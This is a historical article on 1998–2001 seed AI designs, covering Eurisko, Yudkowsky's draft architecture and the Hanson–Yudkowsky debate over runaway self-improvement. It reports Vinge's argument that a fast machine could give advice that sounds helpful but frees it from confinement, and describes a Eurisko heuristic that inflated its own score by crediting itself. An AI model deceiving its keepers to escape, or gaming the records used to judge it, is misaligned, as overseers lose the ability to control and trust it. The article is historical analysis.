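# Seed AI designs for self-improving general intelligence, 1998 to 2001

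## Self-improving machines before 1998

A seed AI is a hypothetical computer program that understands its own workings well enough to rewrite itself, and that uses each gain in ability to improve the next rewrite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published designs for such a program between 1998 and 2002. He was one of a handful of people then planning a general AI, a machine able to learn and solve problems across many domains, as people can. Researchers have called this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, since the early 2000s. Ben Goertzel's company in New York was building a system named Webmind, Hugo de Garis was trying to evolve artificial brains in computer hardware, and several writers expected a thinking system to emerge from the internet. Some of these people believed that a machine would pass human ability by improving its own code, but none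 of them built one that did.

The hope for self-improving machines starts from the fact that a program is a text that other programs can process. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into instructions for the processor, and an optimizing compiler produces faster instructions without changing what the code does. A compiler is also a program, so a programmer can run an optimizing compiler on its own source code, but the gains run out quickly. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) estimated the gains in a case like this at perhaps 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second, and nothing after a few more. The faster compiler still finds only the optimizations that the slower one found. Recursive self-improvement would escape this limit, because each improvement would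 make the system better at finding further improvements. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015.

### A new word for an older idea

Yudkowsky defined the term "seed AI" on an email list on 24 November 1999. Another member, Rob Harris, had dismissed the fear that a seed AI might become a self-aware enemy of humanity. In his reply, *Re: AI* (1999), Yudkowsky wrote that he "was the person who invented the term" and described a seed AI as a program that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes clever enough to create nanotechnology, with which it could build more hardware. By self-awareness he meant only that the program has a model of itself, not that it has conscious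 experience.

The claim that Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" rests on his own word, though Harris had used it as a term the list already knew. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gives a second definition, which adds that the program starts out less intelligent than a human. Its builders therefore don't need to know how to make a machine as intelligent as themselves, only one that understands programs well enough to start improving itself.

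In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good expected the first such machine to consist largely of artificial neural circuitry, and he declined to guess what principles its successors would devise. His argument starts with a machine that already surpasses humans, so it does not explain how a lesser machine might reach that level.

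Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, addressed that gap a year later. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints his view that a program could improve itself substantially only if it had at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving process and could recognize an improvement. Given a model of its own workings, it could treat self-improvement as one more problem to solve. Minsky thought the programs of 1966 were not quite smart enough to do this, because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. John von Neumann, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, had thought there was a critical size below which machines that build machines degenerate, and above which each can build something more complex than itself.

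Most readers in the 1990s learned of the idea from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and called its arrival the Singularity, a point beyond which existing models of the future fail. He thought it could come from intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and machines, or improved human biology. His forecast relied mainly on the steady growth of computing power. Because AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for three decades, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also acknowledged that it might never come if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. In that case, the hardware of the day could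 have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and its growth might level off before reaching that power.

Vinge quoted Good's passage, including the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, and complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge doubted that anyone could keep such a machine confined. He argued that a machine thinking a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise advice that sounded helpful but would also set it free.

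### Eurisko

None of these authors offered a design. Douglas Lenat at Stanford University came closest to a working example. His work began with AM, a mathematics program he finished for his doctorate in 1976. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. One rule was to generalize any concept that had few examples. AM applied these rules to its concepts, scored the results by standards Lenat had built in, and kept the best. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, AM arrived in this way at numbers, addition, multiplication and the primes. After some 200 discoveries, it began to define useless concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to under 10.

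Lenat concluded that AM's heuristics for sets did not suit number theory, which the program had moved into. It needed new heuristics, so he built Eurisko to search for them as AM had searched for mathematical concepts. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), the program stored every concept as a "unit", a record with named slots for properties such as the concept's type, its creator and its worth on a scale up to 1000. Heuristics were also units, with slots for the conditions under which they applied and the actions to take, so any rule that edited concepts could also edit rules. The program kept an agenda of tasks ordered by priority. It took the top task, ran the relevant heuristics, and recorded how long they took and what they produced.

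Lenat traced one case from start to finish. A heuristic called H12 had a long record of use, and under another heuristic, any operation that had often succeeded was worth generalizing. Eurisko added this task to its agenda and later made a variant of H12 by replacing an AND with an OR in the slot for its preliminary conditions. The variant passed the preliminary test much more often than H12 but was truly relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a condition. Eurisko gave the new heuristics only a limited chance of being followed, tracked their performance, and eventually kept that one and a variant of another.

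Eurisko became famous through a war game. In the Trillion Credit Squadron contest of the game Traveller, each player designs a futuristic naval fleet on a fixed budget, under rules that fill hundreds of pages. A ship has about 50 parameters with about ten values each, so there are roughly 10^50 possible designs for a single ship, and a fleet may hold up to 100 ships. Lenat entered 146 game concepts by hand and supplied a conventional starting fleet. Eurisko varied the fleet, simulated a battle, compared the winner with the loser, and turned the difference into a design rule that guided the next variations. According to Johnson, it simulated about 10,000 battles.

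Most human entrants brought about 20 large ships with enormous guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armored and equipped with many small weapons. It also had one tiny craft that no normal weapon could hit, an idea that came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat had survived round after round. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organizers changed the rules, and a new Eurisko fleet won in 1982.

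Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the victories and Eurisko 40 percent. Every morning he had gone through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. The winning ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and staffed them with 101. The first hit left 100, which was enough for the ship to fight on as before.

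Eurisko's other success was in chip design. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons applied it to three-dimensional microelectronic devices, which a new laser technique had made it possible to fabricate. Eurisko generated an arrangement of materials, computed its inputs and outputs, and checked whether the behavior matched any useful function. About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. One was a small device that computed the logical functions NAND and OR at the same time, and it became the building block of the group's later designs. Eurisko also produced a new memory cell, but its usefulness was doubtful because, by Lenat's account, the most efficient place to build it was on the surface of a Möbius strip.

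Eurisko's attempts to modify itself matter more to the later history of seed AI than either of its successes. Lenat described about half of the program's own functions to it as units, along with 200 common functions of Lisp, the language he had written it in. Eurisko then tried replacing a slower equality test in its code with a faster, stricter one, and vice versa. A few swaps helped, but most were useless or introduced errors. Lenat had also represented the program's main control loop as editable units, so that it could rewrite how it chose and carried out its work. Those changes "always resulted in bugs". He explained that large programs are so delicate that almost any random change breaks something. Changes succeeded where each slot held a few lines of code of a known kind and purpose.

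Eurisko could also fail when its code worked. One of the first heuristics it produced rose almost to the maximum worth, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever a conjecture was rated highly, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Minsky had asked for a program that could recognize an improvement, but Eurisko could alter the records it used to do so. Lenat found this hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small layer that the rest of the system could not modify.

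### Why it stalled, and what others doubted

Eurisko's self-modification did not build on itself. In about 500 hours on mathematics it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting, 11 of which were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat's explanation of his programs' limits changed over the years. He first blamed AM's decline on its lack of new heuristics. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown put more emphasis on representation. Useful mathematical ideas happen to be short expressions in Lisp, so small edits to one often yield another. This was not true of heuristics that ran to 60 lines of code, and Lenat got results only after he split them across dozens of specialized slots, with about three lines in each. By 1987 he was arguing that the larger problem was the programs' lack of much of the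 everyday knowledge that people share.

Tom Dietterich (1987) objected in *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list, that nobody had tested any of these explanations. He wrote that after more than ten years the field still did not understand why AM had worked. Dietterich suspected that AM's operations generated a space dense in interesting mathematics, so that clever guidance hardly mattered. He had some evidence from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, who had rediscovered addition, multiplication, logarithms and more by applying a set of operators by brute force.

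Others had trouble establishing what the program did. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it as their example of research based on an impressive program whose theoretical content stays unclear, and called its techniques "somewhat obscure". Ken Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, rebuilt parts of both AM and Eurisko at MIT and examined how AM discovered numbers. AM had produced a class of lists in which every element was the same symbol, so the lists differed only in length. Lenat, rather than AM, named this class "Numbers". The heuristic that produced the class fired only once, because it could not work on the kind of concept it had just produced. Haase argued that discovery programs in general halt unless what they produce can be used as input to the same process.

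These criticisms apply mainly to AM and do not undermine Eurisko's tournament victories. But outsiders could do little to check Eurisko, since Lenat did not share its source code. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI, or of any AI, and guessed that a thousand programmers would be playing with it if they could get the code. A programmer who goes by White_Flame describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* how the files turned up in November 2023 in a Stanford archive, where they had been password-protected until Lenat's death. Another enthusiast has since run Eurisko with almost no changes.

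### The field in 1998

By 1998 Lenat had spent more than a decade on Cyc. Eurisko had needed a person to type in new concepts for every domain, and according to LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI, that burden led him to build Cyc. Cyc is a database of millions of common-sense concepts and facts, with a program that draws inferences from them. Lenat bet that a machine must know a great deal before it can discover much, and some designers of general AI would bet on the opposite.

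Elsewhere the successes were narrow. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match by examining about 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess. Many researchers were wary of larger claims after seeing the market for expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' knowledge, boom and collapse in the 1980s. Haase had remarked that AM made superintelligent machines seem imminent, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. Even Yudkowsky, who was planning an AI industry, avoided promising to replace human experts, which he called "the shiny sparkly minefield of AI".

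People who wanted to discuss machines beyond human intelligence tended to do it outside the universities, and much of the argument over seed AI took place on the Extropians mailing list. The Extropians, who took their name from "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy, hoped that technology would remove the limits on human lifespan and intelligence. Plans for a superhuman AI were an ordinary topic on their list, and anyone with an email account could join in. In 1999, a year after writing the first draft of his design, Yudkowsky answered Harris there.

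## The first draft of a seed AI design, 1998

Yudkowsky, then still a teenager, first set out a design for a seed AI on a web page titled "Coding a Transhuman AI", using "transhuman" to mean more intelligent than any human. Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE*, a message to the Extropians list on 7 September, called it "a fairly massive tome, about halfway complete at 210K", which is perhaps 35,000 words. One of his joking subtitles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps", after Vinge's fictional name for a superintelligence, a Power. The page is hard to find today, but its table of contents, a companion essay and Yudkowsky's answers to readers give the outline of the design.

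Yudkowsky posted the draft unfinished because a debate was starting. The economist Robin Hanson had gathered comments on Vinge's prediction in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and then opened the discussion to anyone on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. One commentator, Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead at once to drastically superintelligent machines. In the companion essay, *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection anyone had raised, because it was a question about how minds work and therefore had an answer. He began listing the properties of a seed AI that would affect that answer, then realized that the list should be a page of its own.

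### Domain modules

Yudkowsky built the design out of "domdules", short for domain modules, each of which represented one domain. Matt Gingell, a reader on the list, took these for bodies of specialist knowledge connected by a central model of the world, a traditional arrangement in AI. Yudkowsky replied that both points were wrong. A domdule held codelets, or small pieces of program, and its domain was something like causality or similarity, not cars or the French Revolution. The world-model was a way of viewing the contents of all the domdules together, including the links between them, rather than a separate component. If a cup falls off a table, for example, a spatial module might represent its path and a causal module the push that started it. The AI's model of the event would be those two descriptions and the connection between them.

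Yudkowsky credited David Marr, a vision researcher at MIT, with having already invented the concept of domdules. *Marr's Approach to Vision* (Poggio, 1981) attributes the foundations of a new computational approach to biological vision largely to Marr, who died in 1980. Marr divided seeing into three stages. The first produces a "primal sketch", which marks where brightness changes in the image and how those changes are arranged in two dimensions. The second produces a "2½-D sketch", which gives the depth and orientation of the visible surfaces from the viewer's position. The third produces a 3-D model of the object that does not depend on the viewpoint. For a coffee cup, the three stages would give the outlines, then the curved front surface, then a cylinder with a handle.

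Yudkowsky was most interested in the middle stage. A passage from the draft, quoted by a reader in a reply to him, describes Marr's intermediate layers as "a series of ordered extractions of increasingly high-level features", which take a lot of computer code to produce. The layers are not random or statistical, but they are not yet thoughts about cups. He wanted the same kind of layers in a general AI, and one section of the draft contrasted this "grounding" with symbols and with "stochastics", or methods based on chance. The day after announcing the draft, Yudkowsky named Marr's theory as one of the few major successes in AI's "vast wasteland of useless failures". The others were neural networks, Eurisko, the speech-understanding program Hearsay II, and Copycat, a program that made analogies.

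In June 1999 Emlyn O'Regan, who had been reading the draft, asked for more information about Marr's 2.5D model. Yudkowsky answered that Marr deserved the credit, but "what we need is not 2.5D vision; we need 2.5D code". At the lowest level a program is a string of characters, and at the highest it has a purpose, such as sorting a list. Human programmers have no sense organ for the levels between, so they work them out by deliberate reasoning. In *Singularity Analysis* Yudkowsky compared this to learning geometry without a visual cortex. He wanted to give the AI a "codic cortex". *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) later explained that this cortex would notice low-level features of code, then mid-level, then high-level features.

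The draft was too confident about the model it borrowed from. Yudkowsky wrote that researchers knew they were on the right track because some of the algorithms had turned out to match computations in the brain. But according to the cognitive scientist Shimon Edelman, a theory of image understanding based on recovering the 3-D structure of objects did poorly both as an account of human vision and as a method for machine vision. One reason is that the boundaries between objects depend partly on the observer's interpretation. A simple program can find every loop and function in a piece of code exactly, but identifying what the code is for raises a similar difficulty, because that depends on the people who use it.

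### From representing to inventing

The draft broke thinking about a domain into four stages: representing, noticing, understanding and inventing, or RNUI. When Rob Harris asked how anyone could make a program "understand", Yudkowsky referred him to the section on these stages. The section's premise was that understanding something requires both a representation of it and further processes that work on that representation. Yudkowsky argued that a person with unlimited time and paper could simulate another person's brain one neuron at a time and probably never have any idea what that person was thinking.

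Take a program far simpler than anything he had in mind. It reads the sales figures for three regions and prints each with 20 percent tax added:

```
a = read("north")
print(a * 1.2)
b = read("south")
print(b * 1.2)
c = read("east")
print(c * 1.2)
```

To represent the program, the AI would store its commands, names and order in a form that all the domdules can use. A similarity domdule might then notice that the six lines fall into three pairs with the same shape, which differ only in a variable and a region. To understand the pattern, a causal domdule would trace where each printed number comes from. It would find that each pair works without the others, and that the variables a, b and c only carry a number from one line to the next. The program therefore performs one operation three times. With that knowledge the AI could invent a replacement:

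```
for region in ["north", "south", "east"]:
    print(read(region) * 1.2)
```

Only the causal trace could show that the six lines were safe to shorten. The repetition would look the same if a line further down used b again, but the shorter version would then break the program.

Yudkowsky's general rule was that any regularity in a program belongs in a smaller piece of code. He said such insights had led him to throw out hundreds of kilobytes of his own programs. The largest reductions in code came from what he called adaptive code, in which the program learns to do what the programmer used to do. In the sales program, a person still has to type in the names of the regions. An adaptive version would find them in the data, so nobody would need to edit it when the company opened an office in the west.

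The draft's sections on symbols and memory dealt with how the AI could keep what it learned. Yudkowsky believed that symbolic thought probably requires a module that finds the quality a set of experiences share and extracts it as the core of a symbol. After many programs like the one above, the AI might have a symbol for "the same operation on different inputs". The symbol's meaning would come from those cases, not from a label a programmer had typed in.

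The AI would also use reflexive reasoning to observe its own thinking. It would record which heuristic had found the repetition and whether the search had been worth the time. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a chess player who moves a rook, sees the result, and can attribute it either to the move or to how he chose it. He doubted that a designer could leave self-observation out of a useful AI. Eurisko would have collapsed if it could not learn which of its heuristics worked. And once two modules can think about each other, the system is in some sense already thinking about itself.

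Even the AI's goals were data it could examine. In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) described each goal as a token with slots for its justification, similar to how Lenat stored concepts in Eurisko. By then Yudkowsky was calling the architecture "Elisson". The draft proposed that the AI start with provisional goals. Its section on the "Prime Directive" was subtitled "No Asimov Laws", after the rules that bind the robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction.

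### Deliberate thought at machine speed

The later part of the draft showed the AI as a whole, with a sample thought long enough to need its own table of contents and a section on "The AI Advantage", the benefit of joining deliberate thought to fast, simple computation. Yudkowsky explained this by imagining a combination of Deep Blue and Kasparov that could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and "blink out for a fraction of a second" while a million moves went by. With closer integration, Kasparov's impression of each position would already contain information from a million others. An AI that could program in this way would perceive large stretches of code as they ran, and Yudkowsky expected it to find debugging incredibly easy.

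In another section, "Self-swallowing compilers", Yudkowsky accepted that running an optimizing compiler on itself "doesn't go to infinity". He considered optimization useless except where it frees computing power for more intelligence. A seed AI would also have to design abilities it did not yet have, which would require understanding its own architecture. In answer to More, Yudkowsky guessed that this would be the last great obstacle, and that an AI that got past it would "go all the way".

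### What readers objected to

O'Regan had also asked in June what environment the AI would live in, such as a simple simulated space or the full world of vision and language. Yudkowsky answered that the AI already had code, a richer environment than any person had ever seen. A month later, O'Regan responded that an AI needs some definition of "optimal" to optimize itself, and that this definition has to come from outside the code. Optimizing code only to get better at optimizing code seemed to him circular and empty.

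Yudkowsky replied that the ability to optimize code came from several domdules together, including ones for causal analysis, combinatorial design, and code, and a "heuristic soup", rather than from a single module that would have to improve itself. Any real optimization task would break up into smaller problems for different domdules, and the AI could measure how each domdule performed and improve it separately. The next day Yudkowsky compared this to a corporation whose many specialties all work together to improve each one. He also gave an example in the style of Eurisko, in which the AI applies the heuristic "examine nearby cases" to the heuristic "investigate extreme cases" and gets "investigate cases close to extremes", a specific new rule that it can test.

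This answers the charge of emptiness better than it answers the charge that the standard must come from outside. Yudkowsky said Eurisko's self-improvement was not sterile partly because its heuristics were also being improved for many other problems. In the fleet game, for instance, Eurisko used simulated battles to judge its ideas. Yet he also said that a seed AI would not need other problems, because self-optimization contained enough variety. Other environments would be useful only as sources of analogies and as gradual paths to ideas it might not reach otherwise. Eurisko's record doesn't support that stronger claim, since its improvements to itself did not accumulate.

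In September, Gingell raised a different objection, that anyone who has written a program that can understand and improve itself in new and open-ended ways has already solved the interesting part of the problem. Yudkowsky answered "Precisely", and called writing such a program the entire problem of seed AI. He thought the rest of the field avoided this problem by building one piece at a time, on a scale that a small team could finish in a year, while he had acknowledged how large a complete mind would be. But the four stages of RNUI mainly specify what the program would have to do. Without a working program, nobody could tell whether codelets would progress from noticing to understanding in code that their programmers had not foreseen.

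### Why he had not started building

O'Regan's first question to Yudkowsky in June 1999 was whether he had begun to build "this beast". He had not, and he said he needed three things. The first was massive hardware, spread across a faster internet and pooled by something like distributed.net, a project that combined the spare time of volunteers' computers. The second was open-source volunteers who could write a new kind of software, and the third was the will of the computing community to do it. He was working mostly on the first two.

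Yudkowsky could not say how much hardware a seed AI would need. In *Singularity Analysis* he had allowed that even a crude one might take a hundred times the power of a human brain, or that a well-written one might match a person with a tenth of the brain's power. He also worried that computers would stop improving. He thought Intel could keep making faster chips because Microsoft's software kept using up the extra speed, and that Microsoft was beginning to fail at this.

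His remedy was "scalable software", which gives better results, not just faster ones, when it has more computing power. Deep Blue was an example, because a faster machine could search further ahead and play better chess. If word processors and accounting programs worked this way, he reasoned, customers would keep paying for faster chips, and the industry would produce the hardware that a seed AI needed. He was therefore designing a programming language for adaptive code, which he expected to succeed object-oriented programming, the dominant style of the time. Programmers would use it for ordinary software first, and eventually for Elisson.

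The draft had grown to 343K by September 1999. On 18 May 2000, Yudkowsky announced version 2.0a in a second message headed *SITE*. This version was a new text of 180K and was also unfinished.

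## The 1998 dispute over whether self-improvement would run away

Lenat's Eurisko had improved itself a little and then stopped. Yudkowsky expected a better design to keep improving, and in September 1998 Robin Hanson challenged him to say why. The exchange grew out of a discussion Hanson had organized about Vinge's prediction. Hanson had invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did, including More, Yudkowsky and Hanson himself. Vinge answered them, and the debate then moved to the Extropians list. It was meant to end on 20 September, but Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing on the 28th.

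In his comment on Vinge, More said he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He accepted that a human-level AI could soon become a faster one, but he didn't think speed would make it much more capable. A dog that thinks very fast, he argued, still can't play chess. A fast human-level mind would still have to run experiments and wait for results, and human researchers can already gain speed by dividing a problem among many people. His main argument was that human-level intelligence already exists in humans, and cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. He saw no reason for AIs to do better unless someone had fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, and he thought large gains might take years, decades or even centuries.

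### The Transcend Point

Yudkowsky (1998) answered More on 7 September in *Human AI to superhuman*, with extracts from *Singularity Analysis*. The essay describes a seed AI by three quantities. Power is the raw computing power the AI runs on, intelligence is what it can do, and efficiency is the level of intelligence it achieves at each level of power.

In the short run, the AI's computing power is constant or at least limited, even if the limit is the whole internet. It rises only as fast as the chip industry can raise it, until the AI is clever enough to advance the technology itself. Before then, the AI can become more intelligent only by becoming more efficient, which it does by using its intelligence to optimize its own code. Becoming more intelligent therefore makes it more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again.

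The AI "bottlenecks" when extra intelligence brings almost no extra efficiency. Yudkowsky wrote this as de/di, the slope of efficiency plotted against intelligence, being close to zero. At the Transcend Point, a gain in intelligence improves efficiency so much that the next gain is at least as large, or large enough to keep the process going. Yudkowsky supposed that this would lead the AI to a Singularity Point, where gains in intelligence also raise its power because it can design better hardware. He left open whether growth would then continue forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or stop at some level unimaginably far above the human one.

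A simple series, which is not Yudkowsky's own, illustrates the idea. Suppose a programmer makes an AI one unit more intelligent, and every gain triggers a further gain k times as large. The total gain is

```
1 + k + k² + k³ + ... = 1/(1 - k)     for k below 1
```

If each round of self-improvement yields k times the gain of the round before, one unit of improvement by the programmer leads to a total of 2 units when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. At k = 1, every round adds another full unit, so the total has no limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the last. The Transcend Point is where k reaches 1. Yampolskiy's self-optimizing compiler, with gains of 20 percent and then 3 percent, has a k of about 0.15.

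Growth could be slow even with k above 1 if each round took decades, because the series tracks growth per round rather than per year. The value of k can also change. It is the product of the efficiency an AI gains per unit of intelligence and the intelligence it gains per unit of efficiency. Either rate could fall as the easy improvements run out, or rise as the AI acquires new abilities. Much of the dispute is about how k changes as the AI gets smarter.

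Yudkowsky expected a bottleneck, then a "sharp snap upwards". He thought an AI that could only optimize what it already had would get stuck, and that this had happened to Eurisko because it could not program new domains for itself. The snap would come once an AI understood its own architecture. He guessed the rise would start below human intelligence, pass it rapidly, and halt only when the AI could quickly build new infrastructure, for example with nanotechnology.

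Yudkowsky argued that the hardware could change this course, and that a less efficient AI would have the more dramatic takeoff. Suppose a crude seed AI needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. Once its code is as efficient as the brain, its old intelligence takes up only 1 percent of the machine, and the rest is free for further growth. An AI that matches a person on a tenth of the brain's power has no such spare capacity, and might stay at the human level through two or three doublings of computing power. Yudkowsky thought such a pause would last ten years at most.

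### Whether the human level is a ceiling

Yudkowsky also offered an argument for More's side that More had not used. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, so minds in general might get stuck at that level. He wrote that "the same place as all the other sentients" would not be a bad guess for where AIs will stop improving.

Yudkowsky then tried to answer this argument. Genes set up the process that wires the human brain, and a person's intelligence has no influence on how that process works. The human brain therefore never had the loop that a seed AI would have, so the level humans reached is weak evidence of where such a loop would stop. Brains may also have stopped growing for an unrelated reason, because extra neurons need food. He put the brain's share of the body's energy at about 20 percent.

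This reply works well against the idea of a universal ceiling, but less well against More's own argument. People can't rewrite their brains, but they can write AI programs, and by 1998 decades of work had not produced one that matched human intelligence. An AI of merely human ability would face the same research problem. Yudkowsky answered that no such AI would be merely human, because it would combine human-style thought with a computer's speed and so would program far better than its makers. He had no way to measure this advantage. He also claimed that giving a mental ability more neurons enhances it very easily, but he based this on something he had "personally witnessed" and acknowledged that it was hard to prove formally.

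### Hanson's appeal to history

Hanson, an economist then studying health policy at Berkeley, asked in his reply of 8 September what Yudkowsky's forecast was based on, if not other cases in which intelligence has grown. He argued that humans have been improving themselves for a long time, and that if being smart means knowing and being able to do a lot, as a six-year-old might define it, people today are vastly more intelligent than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago.

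In that history, people made the easy, large improvements first. A smarter creature is better able to make any particular improvement, but the remaining ones are harder, which counteracts this advantage. Hanson had given examples in his comment on Vinge. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable concepts first, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Average IQ scores had risen dramatically over a century, but without accelerating. In terms of the series, Hanson expected k to fall.

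Hanson also argued that growth is social, meaning that the whole world economy improves together rather than one creature improving itself. He had made this case on the same list before. He wrote that good ideas are plentiful and that the expense lies in the "grunge work" of trying them out, which depends on the size of the world market for computers. Raw intelligence, in his view, helps only a little in picking the ideas that will succeed. AIs that improved their own hardware and software would make the economy grow faster, but he saw no reason to expect a sudden explosion. Max More similarly thought that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of others, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organizations.

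Hanson thought explosive growth was possible. In June, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) had described two modes of economic growth. In the familiar slow mode, people's preference for having things sooner limits the rate of return on investment. In the fast mode, only the world's wealth limits how much is invested. Historical trends suggested to him that the economy might switch to the fast mode in roughly another century and a half, and a new technology could cause the switch sooner only if it greatly raised the rate of return.

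Finally, he argued that large, easy improvements are rare and that growth comes mainly from accumulating many small ones. Yudkowsky disagreed. He saw a history of "breakthroughs and bottlenecks", with long periods of stability followed by sudden leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. He saw the same pattern in the history of AI, with a handful of big successes and little in between.

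Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, proposed a test of whether most progress in AI came from half a dozen big insights. If it did, someone could write them all on one short page, and a reader who mastered it could program AI almost as well as the experts. Since nobody could learn the trade that way, he concluded that the field depends on many little insights, which people collect over years of reading and practice.

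Yudkowsky promptly wrote down five such insights. The insight behind neural networks was to let many small, trainable parts learn a pattern that a programmer would otherwise have to specify. Eurisko's was that heuristics that apply to any domain can also apply to heuristics themselves. He added that the essential idea of general relativity fits into two sentences but takes years to understand, and he considered it one very complex insight rather than many little ones.

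These are fair summaries, but nobody could rebuild Eurisko from one sentence. Lenat got results only after he split his heuristics into dozens of specialized slots, which is the sort of small lesson Hanson meant. Hanson had the better evidence on this point, but his test doesn't show that small insights must come slowly. John Clark, another member of the list, asked what would happen if progress needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovery increased astronomically. Hanson answered that he would need to hear why the rate should increase that much.

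Hanson also pointed out that Lenat, Eurisko's author, had concluded from it that researchers had already found most of the big wins, and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge, as he was doing in Cyc. Yudkowsky replied, "Lenat's wrong", arguing that Cyc had failed all its major goals. If Cyc did fail, that is stronger evidence against its way of storing common sense than against the need for common sense, and Yudkowsky accepted that such knowledge might be important.

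The evidence from evolution was weaker than either man's evidence from AI. Hanson objected that the rise of the Cro-Magnons was quick only compared with a million years. He added that it seemed to have raised the rate of growth rather than the level, since the Cro-Magnon population did not grow a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky answered that human intelligence had jumped and that culture and population had then grown faster, but intelligence had never fed back into itself. He also cited new work by the biologist Allen Orr, who had modeled adaptation as a few large mutations and many small ones. Hanson looked up the paper and found that Orr had assumed a sudden change in the environment followed by stability, so the result could not be evidence that evolution works that way. Yudkowsky used the fossil record to defend the wider theory, but agreed that it was not necessarily relevant to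 a seed AI.

By 23 September they were closer to agreement on the history of AI. Hanson thought researchers had found the big concepts early and fewer and fewer since. Better hardware still led to new ones, but none large enough to make AI programs ten times as productive on average. Yudkowsky accepted this as a description of the past and present, but not of what was left to find. Hanson also asked if Yudkowsky knew how stereotypical it was for young people new to AI to believe that their untested designs would change everything. Yudkowsky did know, and replied that every now and then some youngster is right.

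### Whether any comparison is fair

Yudkowsky argued more broadly that history could not settle the question. When Hanson first asked for his grounds, he replied, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He held that no intelligence in nature enhances itself. Evolution improves humans, which he wrote as B optimizing A, but a seed AI would be C optimizing C. He later developed this difference into a distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Hanson answered that cultures choose what adults teach the young, and so change themselves as much as anyone could require.

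On 17 September Hanson tried to narrow the argument by listing possible comparisons, including the evolution of the biosphere, economic growth, animal learning, the growth of cities, scientific progress and advances in computer hardware, and asking which Yudkowsky would accept. "None, of course", Yudkowsky replied. He said his theory had advanced "enough to disprove, but not to prove", and that the valid reasons for believing his hypothesis were accessible only through technical knowledge. Hanson had asked what empirical support such a theory could have. In a later message, also headed *Singularity*, he asked why he could find no coherent analysis in favor of explosive growth that had been through editorial review.

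Yudkowsky was right that Hanson's examples differ from a seed AI in an important way. In most of them, human brains of roughly fixed ability do the improving, so they can't show what happens when that ability is itself being improved. The rise in IQ scores comes closest to showing that. But rejecting every comparison meant that Yudkowsky could no longer use his own, the Cro-Magnons and the printing press. He accepted this, and wrote that analogies in favor of the Singularity were as worthless as those against it. He then had no comparisons to support his prediction, which was about a program nobody had written.

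### The shape of the curve

Yudkowsky then fell back on positive feedback, which he said would produce a sharp jump even if no big insights were left to find. Hanson (1998), in *AI big wins*, called this argument muddled. He argued that positive feedback and the ability to redesign AI programs had both existed for a long time, so neither was a reason to expect a break with history.

Yudkowsky responded by redefining his terms, replacing efficiency with "optimization" (the speed and size of code). He conceded that intelligence was not well defined and suggested measuring it by particular tasks, such as writing programs. Hanson put this into symbols, with P for power, O for optimization and I for intelligence. An AI that devotes itself to improving P does so at a rate A(P, O, I), and the functions B and C give the corresponding rates for O and I.

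"Exactly", Yudkowsky wrote back. He assumed that A would be zero until late in the process, because an early AI could not do research on chips. Holding O constant as well for simplicity, he described the growth of intelligence in steps:

```
first gain:   C(P, O, I)
second gain:  C(P, O, I + first gain)
third gain:   C(P, O, I + first gain + second gain)
```

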